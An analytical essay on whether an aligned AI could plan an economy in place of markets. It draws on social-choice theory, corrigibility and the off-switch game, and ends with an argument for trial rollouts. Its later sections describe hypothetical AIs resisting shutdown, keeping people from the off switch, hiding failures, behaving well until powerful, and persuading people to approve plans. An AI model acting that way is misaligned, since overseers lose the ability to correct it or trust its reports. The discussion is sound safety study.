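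Hayek compared people who want a plan but haven't agreed on its aims to a group that agrees to travel together before choosing where to go. They may all have to make a journey that most of them don't want. Phrases such as "common welfare" hide the disagreement until officials have to turn them into a plan. Parliament then fails to agree, voters lose patience, and people call for experts to take over. An aligned AI would be a very tempting choice of expert, but people could all want it to run the economy and still disagree about what it should aim for.

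He argued that nobody could write the code because the needs of millions of people are too many for one mind to take in, and because scales of value exist only in individual minds and often conflict with one another. An AI might overcome the first difficulty, but it could know everyone's scale of values perfectly and still not have a common one.

This argument works best against a planner that decides what each person receives, and is weaker against one that gives people tokens and produces what they buy, because their purchases then determine how many holidays and roofs to supply. People would then need to agree only on how many tokens each person gets, how much to invest, and shared things such as clean air and railway routes. Governments in market economies must settle many of these questions too. Goldstein and Salib think democracies can settle them despite deep moral disagreement, because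 legislatures can strike compromises and rights protect minorities. Hayek added that people agree more easily on things that serve many purposes, as when two families both want a road, one to visit relatives and the other to deliver fish.

Hayek also claimed that once a state directs more than about half of national income, as he said Germany's did by 1928, it indirectly controls almost everything. That looks too strong. French government spending has exceeded half of national income for decades, but much of it goes to pensions and benefits, which people spend as they like.

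Hayek's more lasting point is that under a planner, what people can have depends on a judgement about whose purpose matters more. When someone can't afford a thing in a competitive market, the reason is that other people want the same resources, not that anyone disapproves of the purchase. Hayek's example is a job applicant who doesn't look the part but badly wants to work in a shop. An employer might hire the applicant at lower pay, whereas an authority that fixed wages and selected people by an objective test would ignore how much the applicant wanted the job. An AI could take account of that desire, but it would also have to decide how much the desire should count.

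### Three rankings that form a circle

In 1951 Arrow asked whether any rule could combine people's rankings into a ranking for society. He wanted the rule to meet these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have, and always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
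- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a few basic fairness conditions all at once when there are three or more options. Majority voting shows the difficulty. Suppose three people rank what to keep running in a power shortage.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
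| Nurse | Homes | Smelter | Trains |
| Smelter worker | Smelter | Trains | Homes |
| Commuter | Trains | Homes | Smelter |

Two of the three prefer homes to the smelter, two prefer the smelter to trains, and two prefer trains to homes. There is no best option, because a majority prefers something else to each one. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whoever chooses the order can choose the result. Starting with homes against the smelter leads to trains, and starting with the smelter against trains leads to homes. An AI that only arranged the votes could therefore greatly influence the plan.

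Arrow's theorem allows for reasonable ways to make collective decisions, though people sometimes take it to rule them all out. Some questions rarely produce circles. For example, Parson suggests that a legislature might choose a number for how much an AI should value the future. If each legislator has a favourite number and likes others less the further they are from it, the middle favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. Circles can return if legislators vote on packages of several numbers at once.

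A planner could also give up on a complete ranking and put one option above another only when everybody agrees. That rule meets Arrow's other conditions, but it doesn't rank the homes against the smelter.

The most important escape is to use more than rankings. If a planner knows how much each outcome would help or hurt each person, on a common scale, it can add up the effects and take into account that the nurse would be freezing while the commuter would only be late. An AI could learn from people's choices how many late trains the nurse would put up with to avoid a cold night. But the nurse's choices can't show whether a cold night is worse for the nurse than a late train is for the commuter. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two, which is at least partly a value judgement.

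None of this is an argument for markets, which don't rank outcomes for society. They produce one outcome, which depends on who owned what at the start.

### Who reads the book

Even unanimous preferences can be a bad guide. In 1970 Sen described two people with one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the other person read it. She would most like him to read it, but would rather read it herself than have it go unread. Both therefore prefer that he read it rather than she.

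If the prude and the other person each decide only whether to read the book themselves, the prude refuses and the other person reads it. Both would prefer the prude to read it instead, so letting them choose for themselves leads to an outcome that isn't Pareto efficient. A planner that tried to satisfy all their preferences would give the book to the prude, who doesn't want to open it.

Sen proved that the conflict is general. No rule that works for every possible set of preferences can both give at least two people the final say over one private matter each and respect every unanimous preference. The conflict affects markets as well as planners. The first welfare theorem avoids it by assuming that nobody minds what other people consume.

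A planner could ignore preferences about other people's private lives, which seems right here. But it would then be deciding which wants count instead of simply giving people what they want. The two could instead sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the other doesn't. Someone would have to check that he read it, and he might refuse to sign because he thinks that what she reads is none of his business, even though he dislikes it.

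### Bidding with clamshells

In 1981, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a case for markets that starts from equality. He imagined castaways dividing an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result has to pass his "envy test", meaning that nobody would prefer what somebody else bought. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that he wanted an auction because the size of a person's share should depend on its opportunity cost to other people, and bids show how much they would have paid.

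Suppose two castaways divide ten units of fish and ten of fruit. One values a unit of fish at 3 and a unit of fruit at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. An equal split gives each of them five units of both goods and a score of 5 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 20. If each has 100 shells to spend instead, the price of both goods settles at 10 shells a unit. The fish lover buys all the fish, the fruit lover buys all the fruit, and each scores 10 × 3 = 30.

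Markets respect disagreement in the sense that the two people haven't had to agree on whether fish is better than fruit, or even discuss it. The equal split also passes the envy test, because neither person can envy an identical share, but the auction makes both people better off than the equal split does while keeping them equal.

### If the planner knew both people

An aligned planner that knew their tastes could hand out the same fish and fruit without an auction, but it would have to be careful about its goal. If the fish lover felt everything four times as strongly, valuing fish at 12 and fruit at 4, a planner that maximised the total score would give this person all the food. Ten units of fruit would add 40 to the fish lover's score and only 30 to the other's. The auction's result wouldn't change, because the fish lover would still have the same number of shells to bid.

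The planner could match the auction's division here by multiplying the two people's scores instead of adding them. If one person's feelings were four times as strong, every product would be four times as large, so the best division would stay the same. The planner could then respect their disagreement without a market, provided it had good information and a rule that treated them as equals. But choosing that rule is a judgement about values. Someone who thinks that deeper feelings deserve more resources would reject both it and Dworkin's equal budgets.

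People might still lose something by not choosing for themselves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon pointed out that we value choices for more than their results. A man who buys his wife a present wants it to express his own feelings and taste, even if an expert could find one she would like more. People also resent having others decide things that adults normally decide for themselves, because it suggests that they aren't competent, even if the decision is exactly the one they would have made.

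A planner that took people's values seriously would probably give each person a budget for most personal goods and let them shop, while those who found shopping tedious could ask it to choose for them. This would keep something like a market for consumers, even though the planner wouldn't need their purchases to learn what they wanted. People's wish to choose what they buy isn't a reason to keep private factories, because few people care who decides how their bread is made.

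### When one person has most of the shells

Dworkin's auction starts from equal budgets, but real markets don't. If the fish lover has 180 shells and the fruit lover has 20, the price of fish settles at 15 shells and that of fruit at 5.

| Method | Fish lover gets | Fruit lover gets | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 fish, 5 fruit | 5 fish, 5 fruit | 20 and 20 |
| Auction, 100 shells each | 10 fish | 10 fruit | 30 and 30 |
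| Auction, 180 and 20 shells | 10 fish, 6 fruit | 4 fruit | 36 and 12 |

The fruit lover now does worse than under the equal split and would swap shares. This market still lets the two disagree about food, but it gives far more weight to one of them. Moderate inequality does no harm in this example because the two want different things. Both still score 30 as long as neither has more than three times as many shells as the other. Inequality matters more when people compete for the same thing, such as land in a city.

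Equal budgets would be unfair to a castaway who had to spend most of his on medicine, just as they would be to the household with the ventilator. Dworkin asked how much insurance people would buy from equal budgets if they didn't know who would fall ill, and proposed taxes and payments to match. Nobody can buy insurance before birth, so somebody has to estimate how much people would have bought. An AI might estimate this well, but it would be doing a planner's job.

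Dworkin's argument is therefore a good reason to let people trade after a large redistribution, but it does little to justify markets as they are. The transfers that the second welfare theorem requires raise the same problem.

### Things that money can't compare

Other critics would object to prices even if everybody were equally rich. Neurath wanted plans in physical units because he thought some options could not be compared using a single unit. Martinez-Alier (1998) describes Neurath's example of two plans that achieve the same result, one using more coal and the other more labour. In a market, the firm with the cheaper process would win. A socialist economy would have to decide how much future people's need for coal should count today, and guess how far solar and water power might replace it.

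How much to discount the future is partly a moral question, and the answer can change a plan completely. Suppose a tonne of coal saved now would be worth $1,000 to people a century from now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that benefit is worth about $370 today, and at 5% less than $8. The planner can't work out which rate to use from statistics on coal and labour. A market price doesn't avoid the question, because people who aren't born yet can't bid.

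The philosopher John O'Neill, who has defended Neurath since the 1990s, argues that people can choose sensibly without measuring their options in a common unit. Somebody can have good reasons for becoming a nurse instead of a musician without giving each career a score. He also thinks sums of money leave out people's reasons. If residents say a road would destroy a wood they have a duty to protect, they are making an argument that others should answer. Recording it as a willingness to pay $50 to save the wood treats the argument as a taste.

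Hayek answered complaints of this kind by arguing that we already trade life against convenience, since we could prevent all deaths from car accidents by abolishing cars and we don't. He suspected that people who object to putting a price on higher values really resent having to choose at all. He was right that scarcity forces such choices on any economy. But choosing to keep cars doesn't commit anybody to a fixed rate of exchange between lives and journeys, and O'Neill never denied that people must choose. The practical problem with having no rate is that spending can be inconsistent. A government might spend ten times as much to save a life on the railways as on the roads, when it could have saved more people with the same money.

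The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1993 to selling certain goods. In her view, people value things in different ways, and markets suit only things that people value for their use, while friends and citizens call for love or respect. Someone who sold a vote would be treating a share in self-government as private property, even if both buyer and seller gained. A planner could be open to the same objection. If it assigned friends to lonely people, or moved votes to whoever would use them best, it too would be treating friendship and citizenship as resources to allocate.

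### Investment without a rate of return

In *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish edition of a *New Left Review* essay, Benanav (2025) designs an economy around Neurath's idea. People and firms would still buy and sell, but in two digital currencies that nobody could exchange for each other. People would spend "credits" on consumption, and firms would use "points" to pay for workers, supplies and premises. A firm that made consumer goods would receive points according to its share of what consumers spent. It couldn't save them or turn them into private income, so it would have little reason to put profit before everything else.

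Public boards would decide on investment. In a conference talk, *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function* (2025), Benanav suggests setting aside perhaps 20% of society's resources each year and dividing them among about twenty boards, for sectors such as energy, housing and health. The boards would work like this:

1. Firms propose projects and state the costs in money, but describe the benefits in kind, such as cleaner air or less exhausting jobs.
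2. Technical reviewers reject any project that costs more than another and does worse by every criterion.
3. Elected representatives of workers, users and local communities vote on the rest, and fund the most popular projects until the budget runs out.

Suppose a housing board can either build new homes or renovate the same number of old ones. The new homes would be more comfortable, but renovating would cause less pollution. Neither plan is better in every way, so the board can't use a formula to choose between them. Board members wouldn't have to agree on values, and could vote for the same project for different reasons. They could also veto projects that undermined something people cared about. Benanav accepts that the results would be "to some extent incoherent", and thinks this lets an economy keep moving despite permanent disagreement.

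The review would help less when there are many criteria. If 1,000 projects score at random on two unrelated criteria, only seven or eight on average survive the comparison. With six criteria, about 270 do, because a project is less likely to have a rival that beats it on every one. An AI could work out the consequences of all 270, but the board would still have a long list to choose from. Arrow's theorem applies to criteria as well as to voters. If a board knows only how projects rank by cleanliness, comfort and so on, no rule for combining those rankings meets all of Arrow's conditions.

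Some incoherence would also waste resources. For example, the transport board might spend 10 million points on cleaner buses, which prevent 1,000 tonnes of pollution, while the energy board spends its last 2 million on shorter shifts and turns down a filter that would have prevented as much pollution for 2 million. If the filter replaced the buses, society would have equally clean air, the shorter shifts, and 8 million points left over. Both boards may have chosen sensibly from the proposals in front of them. To notice the waste, somebody must compare how many points each board spends to prevent a tonne of pollution, and that figure is effectively a price.

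Benanav would give problems that cut across sectors to separate committees, which could catch the largest mistakes. An AI could look for the rest by searching for swaps between boards that were better by every criterion, without deciding how much clean air is worth in hours of free time. Benanav's design shows that people can take investment decisions away from profit-seeking owners and still keep many markets. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) describes a transition that makes these changes one at a time, which would at least let people see how the first boards performed.

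### What people want and what they value

The auction and the planner described so far are both designed to give people what they prefer. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference only ranks one option above another, and it looks the same whether it comes from a considered value, an addiction or social pressure. When somebody keeps scrolling through a social media feed, the company that runs it records a preference for more, although the person may have been looking for friends.

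Preferences also leave out reasons. If society stops accepting slavery, a record of preferences shows only that people's rankings have changed, as they might when clothing fashions change. Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices made while misinformed or addicted. But as Edelman and colleagues reply, deciding which choices to exclude requires a view of what is good for people.

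The criticism applies to markets as much as to planners. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the welfare theorems concern only preferences, and that efficient markets could diverge from what is good for people if well-being consists of things like friendship and art.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to work with a more structured account of values. In an experiment they describe, a language model interviewed Americans about how ChatGPT should answer hard questions, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion. Some people began with a rule from the Bible. When the model asked what they would consider when giving advice, they mentioned things like whether the girl could talk to a trusted mentor. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements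 into a map. In a representative sample, 89% thought both the process and the result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

This is an encouraging result for people who disagree about advice, but an economy is harder. A single answer can mention both a mentor and the girl's conscience, while the same electricity can't run both the smelter and the heating. Two people who shared every value on the map might still disagree about how much of one to give up for another. The method also leaves out slogans and anything people want only as a means to something else. Someone who sincerely believes that scripture should settle the matter could fairly object that the interviewer had softened their view.

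Edelman and colleagues also separate values from mere tastes. This distinction makes sense when deciding what a school or a social network is for, but an economy mostly supplies things people want as a matter of taste. The fruit lover has no deep reason for preferring fruit and shouldn't need one to get it. A planner that tried to find the real values behind people's purchases might help a compulsive gambler, but it would also be judging what everyone else buys.

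People can sometimes make that judgement for themselves. In many countries, gamblers can put their names on a register, and casinos must then turn them away. A personal AI agent could follow similar instructions about food, spending or social media, blocking purchases its user had decided in advance to resist. It would act on the user's considered values instead of a passing impulse, and nobody else would have to decide which was which.

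## Whether people could still correct the economy

Someone who tells a personal AI agent to block their gambling can later tell it to stop. An AI that ran the whole economy would be harder to stop, because it might have reasons to resist and people might be unable to manage without it.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four conditions that a corrigible AI should meet at a minimum:

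- It tolerates people's attempts to change it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates other AIs.

The last condition would matter a great deal for a planner that put a copy of itself in every factory.

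An AI can have a reason to resist correction even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose an AI planner tries to produce as much as possible and learns that people want to change its goal so that it values leisure too. The change would reduce output, so the planner's current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

Simple remedies create new problems. If the programmers penalise deception, the AI still gains by misleading them in ways that their definition of deception leaves out. They could instead reward the AI for shutting down when somebody presses a shutdown button. But if continuing to run is worth 100 to the AI and the reward is 20, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is 150, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. If the reward is exactly 100, the AI gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown, but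 it also has no reason to keep the button working.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a more precise version called "shutdown instructability" and prove that it keeps users from harm and preserves their autonomy. But Nayebi (2026) still starts from the 2015 requirements, and a definition doesn't provide a method for training an AI to satisfy it.

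### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason for an AI to let people keep control. It models an AI that tries to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to approve it or switch the AI off.

Suppose a planner is thinking of replacing a region's small bakeries with one large factory. It believes there is a 0.6 probability that this would make people better off by 10, and that otherwise it would make them worse off by 10. If the human knows which is true, the average results are:

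acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

switching itself off: 0

waiting for the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The AI prefers to wait, because the human will stop the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that the AI never loses by waiting if the human always decides correctly, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the plan might either help or do harm.

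The result changes if the human makes mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. In general, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the AI thinks the plan is probably good, it waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the AI is. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

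The danger is that an AI may wrongly think it is in this position. Suppose the planner is 99% sure that the bakery plan is good, when the evidence supports only 60%, and the human makes mistakes 5% of the time. The planner goes ahead without asking, and people get 2 on average, when they would have got 5.5 if it had asked.

Uncertainty also doesn't help if the AI is uncertain about the wrong thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

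The game also assumes that the AI can learn what people want only from the human's decision. A planner that read every meter and purchase record would have many other sources, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that such an AI might disable its switch, collect the information and then decide for itself. The data that would make a planner more competent could therefore give it less reason to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI can also have reason to disable its switch when it and the human each see only part of the situation. For example, a planner that has detected a crop disease may expect people who don't know about it to veto food rationing.

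Designers can't solve this by making the AI less confident than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt makes an AI less useful, and that the loss is greater when the AI has more options. A planner for a whole economy would have an enormous number of options.

### Many small vetoes

Someone who refuses to buy a loaf of bread vetoes a small part of what the economy does. Shoppers can usually tell without an expert whether they like the bread, so they make few of the mistakes that give an AI reason to ignore a veto. People can also refuse to work for a company, go on strike or organise a boycott.

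Small vetoes can be worth much more than one large veto. Suppose a planner proposes ten independent changes, each with the same odds as the bakery plan, and people know which ones are good.

| What people can refuse | Average total result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Only the whole package | About 25 |
| Each change separately | 60 |

When people can only accept or reject a package of changes as a whole, they usually accept it, including the bad changes, because it usually does more good than harm. An off switch for a whole economy has the same weakness. A planner could let people refuse changes one at a time, for example by giving them tokens to spend, but people would also need somewhere else to spend the tokens.

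In a market, a customer who dislikes one bakery can switch to another. Switching is a form of correction because the bad bakery loses income without anyone having to persuade a majority that it is bad. If it closes, people can still buy bread from other bakeries.

People can't correct every problem in an economy by taking their business elsewhere. A family that stops buying from a factory still breathes its fumes, and a person with no money can't put pressure on sellers by withholding purchases.

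### One switch or none

A corrigible planner has an advantage when everyone must change at once. If factories across a country are poisoning its rivers, people could give the planner one order to stop. In a market, they would need a law, inspectors and courts, and every owner would have a reason to delay. A market is also harder to shut down, because no single person can tell thousands of AIs with different owners to stop.

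People who depend on a planner for food, power and medicine can't easily switch it off. In the off-switch game, people lose nothing by switching off the AI. If doing so instead interrupted deliveries and left people 15 units worse off, they would sensibly allow a plan that left them 10 units worse off, so their veto wouldn't protect them from it. They could reduce this problem by insisting on being able to give narrower orders, such as "return to last month's plan", and by paying people to practise running essential services without the AI.

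To correct the economy, people would also need to know when something was wrong. In a market, they can compare one bakery's bread and prices with another's. If a single planner ran every bakery, its shadow prices (the values it calculates for resources such as flour and labor) might show that its methods were the best it knew of, but they wouldn't show whether a rival could have found better ones.

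Elections would help with obvious failures. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only need to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, without having to recognise the best policy. That should work for a food shortage, but it works less well if the economy grows by 2% a year when it could have grown by 4%. After 30 years, people would be 81% richer than when they started and might be quite satisfied, but they would have 44% less than they could have had. Soviet citizens could at least have compared their economy with Japan's, but if one planner ran the whole world, people would have no other economy to compare theirs with.

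### Whether people would keep their influence in a market

Purchases and strikes work as vetoes only if people have money to spend and firms need their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove both conditions even if no AI seizes power or betrays anyone.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. For over a century, workers have received about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaces workers, the paper argues, that income will go elsewhere and firms will have less reason to produce what people want. Firms that keep humans in charge will lose to those that don't. Governments that get their revenue from AI profits will have less reason to listen to citizens. Owners of AI can use their wealth to influence laws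 and public opinion, and so become richer still.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI firms outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That is a reason to doubt that they will happen soon, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do with an AI that can already run an economy.

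Goldstein and Salib reply that voters won't let themselves starve. If owners of AI received all of a country's income, and the government taxed 60% of it and gave that money to ordinary households, those households would have as much to spend as workers do now, and firms would still compete to serve them.

Goldstein and Salib also dispute the claim that governments could ignore citizens whose taxes they no longer need. The theory behind it comes from studies of countries that live on income from abroad, mainly from oil, which takes few people to produce. A government that taxed AI at home would depend on the AI's owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. Even if one company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think voters could take its wealth.

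They are also less sure that wages would collapse. If AIs were always busy with more valuable work, employers could still profit from hiring people for the rest. They accept that wages could fall sharply if AIs and people needed the same scarce land or energy.

The reply about redistribution is right that people need income, not necessarily jobs. But if that income comes from redistribution, their power as consumers depends on their power as voters. A government that fears losing tax revenue has a reason to listen to the owners of AI, which protects everybody only if ownership is widespread. Redistribution could spread ownership, as Goldstein and Salib say, but the government would already have to be willing to redistribute. And voters could take over a company that owned all the AI only if somebody other than that company could enforce the law. These replies are therefore strongest if democracies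 act early, while governments still need people.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't favor a planner, because a planner wouldn't need workers or taxpayers either, and people would lose their bargaining power all at once. An aligned planner's advantage is that no competitor could force it to put profit before people. But if it turned out not to be aligned, people couldn't use competition or strikes to correct it.

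### Values that nobody can change

Some writers fear value lock-in, in which one set of values permanently controls the future. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make this easier, because AIs could preserve the same goals indefinitely, while human rulers die and their successors change course.

Goldstein and Salib answer that this argument assumes a "dominant institution" with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make one less likely to emerge, and Goldstein and Salib see no reason why groups with different values would agree to create one.

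This answer is reasonable as long as democracies keep their markets. But a country that handed its whole economy to an AI would already have created the economic half of a dominant institution. The answer is therefore a reason not to build such a planner, but it would do little to reassure people already living under one.

Goldstein and Salib also suggest that lock-in might do less harm than people expect, because markets can benefit selfish and unethical people too. That depends on who can take part and what they may trade. Kulveit and colleagues point out that markets have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant. If past values had become permanent, those markets might still exist.

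### Whom the planner would obey

A corrigible planner must accept corrections from somebody. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an AI's developer, the organisation that deploys it and its users may all claim authority over it. A president, a parliament and courts could also claim authority over a national planner. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to build an AI that is corrigible but still refuses to be misused.

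*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to build corrigible AIs, warns that people could use corrections to make an AI serve private interests instead of the public good. A government that could order an AI to stop pollution everywhere could also order it to cut off food to everyone who opposed the government. Such power may also be hard to limit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) says that even fairly successful emergency powers, such as the Roman dictatorship, tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that restrained them weakened.

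A country could divide authority over the planner. Suppose three bodies can give the planner orders. Each has a 10% chance of falling under a faction's control and an 80% chance of noticing a serious mistake by the planner, and these chances are independent.

| Bodies that must agree to an order | Chance that a faction can misuse the planner | Chance that they correct a serious mistake |
|---|---|---|
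| Any one | 27% | 99% |
| Any two | 3% | 90% |
| All three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring two bodies to agree seems a good compromise, but the rule could depend on the type of order. It might let any one body delay a new measure, since a delay usually does limited harm, but require all three to agree to change the planner's goals. No single body should be able to stop food deliveries, because it could threaten to do so to get whatever it wanted.

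These bodies would be less useful if they all got their information from the planner. They would tend to miss the same mistakes, so the chances in the table would no longer be independent.

### A planner that changes what people want

A planner can satisfy people by meeting their wants or by changing those wants to fit what it supplies. If fruit is easy to grow, persuading people to like it may take less effort than catching more fish. The planner could also persuade people to approve its plans, so that they never used their veto.

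*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive AI is in 18,978 written conversations. AI models changed people's views on British policy by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite debaters who had helped choose the topics and prepared for them did. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

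The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. People could hardly tell whether the claims were accurate, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade them about as well as accurate ones. A citizen asked to approve an economic plan might face the same difficulty, with far more claims to check.

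When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people listen to an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had such large effects outside experiments.

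These results are reassuring about chatbots, but less so about a planner. A planner could require a conversation before it assigned someone a flat, and repeat it every month before the effect wore off. It could also change people's wants without talking to them. For example, if it built railways and no roads, more people would grow up liking trains.

Companies influence what people want too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose a free e-book using a search engine or an AI assistant. It found that the assistants could steer people towards titles the researchers had secretly marked as sponsored. In a market, though, a rival can gain by telling customers that another company has misled them. A planner would have no rivals to do this unless people deliberately kept some.

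A ban on all persuasion would go too far, because people need to hear the reasons for a plan. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A country could let a planner explain its plans but have other AIs from different developers check its claims and argue the opposite case.

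### How sure people would need to be

Nobody can be certain that an AI is aligned, so the choice depends partly on how much people stand to gain or lose. Suppose that replacing markets would gain 5 if the AI is aligned and lose 50 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that it is aligned, replacement pays on average only if

5*p* > 50 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 91%. If people could reverse 80% of failures in time and at no cost, the average loss from a misaligned AI would be 10 instead of 50, and *p* would only have to be above 67%. These numbers are made up, but other values show how much depends on them.

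| Share of failures people can reverse | Confidence needed if failure costs 50 | Confidence needed if failure costs 500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 98% |
| 80% | 67% | 95% |
| 95% | 33% | 83% |

So corrigibility could strengthen the case for a planner as much as a large increase in confidence about its alignment would. But people can't assume that 80% of failures are reversible. That might be true of honest mistakes, but a misaligned AI may hide its failures and resist correction. Handing over the economy could also make failures harder to reverse.

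Keeping markets isn't safe either. Suppose people would lose 40 through gradual disempowerment by misaligned AIs working for private firms. They would then lose only 10 more under a misaligned planner than under markets, and would again need only 67% confidence in the planner. Someone who expects markets to fail badly can therefore reasonably accept more risk from a planner.

It is hard to say how much confidence would be justified that people could still correct an economy run by a far more capable AI. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers how such an AI might remain correctable. It might sincerely value accepting correction, but people would have to verify that, which is the alignment problem again. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for an AI that capable. It might be unable to resist, but that contradicts the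 assumption that it is far more capable than people. The remaining possibility is that the AI would decide for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

This argument is not a test result, so it doesn't show that the right figure is below 91%. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's more hopeful idea that rewarding deference in training might make corrigibility stable, but it presents its own version of the idea as a conjecture. For now, a precise figure such as 95% would mostly reflect judgement.

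### Trying one sector at a time

A country could try AI planning in part of its economy before deciding about the rest. For example, an AI could plan the bread supply in ten towns while private bakeries stayed open and anybody could spend their share of the budget there instead. Each customer could still refuse the planner's bread, and people could use prices elsewhere to judge whether the planner was wasting flour or labour.

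Testing an AI before it replaces markets can be worth the delay. Suppose people are 95% confident that an AI is aligned, with the original gain of 5 if it is and loss of 50 if it isn't. Replacing markets immediately would gain 2.25 on average. If a year's trial would expose half of all misaligned AIs and reject no aligned ones, and the delay would reduce the benefits by 0.1, waiting would raise the average gain to about 3.4.

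But a trial would be better evidence of the AI's competence than of its alignment. Soares and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI might behave well until it was powerful enough to avoid correction. An AI that controlled only some bakeries would have little to gain by misbehaving, so good results in ten towns would be weak evidence of how it would act if it controlled the whole economy.

The right to opt out could also distort the results. In health care, if healthy people left and took an average share of the budget with them, the planner would have to treat the sickest patients with too little money. It would look inefficient even if it was doing well. To prevent this, the amount each person took would have to reflect their needs. People also can't opt out of some services individually. Neighbours, for example, have to share the same flood defences.

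The freedom to opt out is also of little use unless the alternatives survive. If private bakeries supplied 40% of a town's bread and could quickly increase their output by half, they could provide 60% of the town's usual supply if the planner failed. If they supplied 10%, they could provide only 15%. A country might therefore limit the planner's share of essential goods, even if most customers preferred the planner's bread.

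The country could lose its baking skills before its bakeries closed. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills once they think AI will replace them, so young people might not train as bakers even if the trial was going well. The country could pay for some to train anyway, and it could set the trial to end on a fixed date unless voters renewed it.
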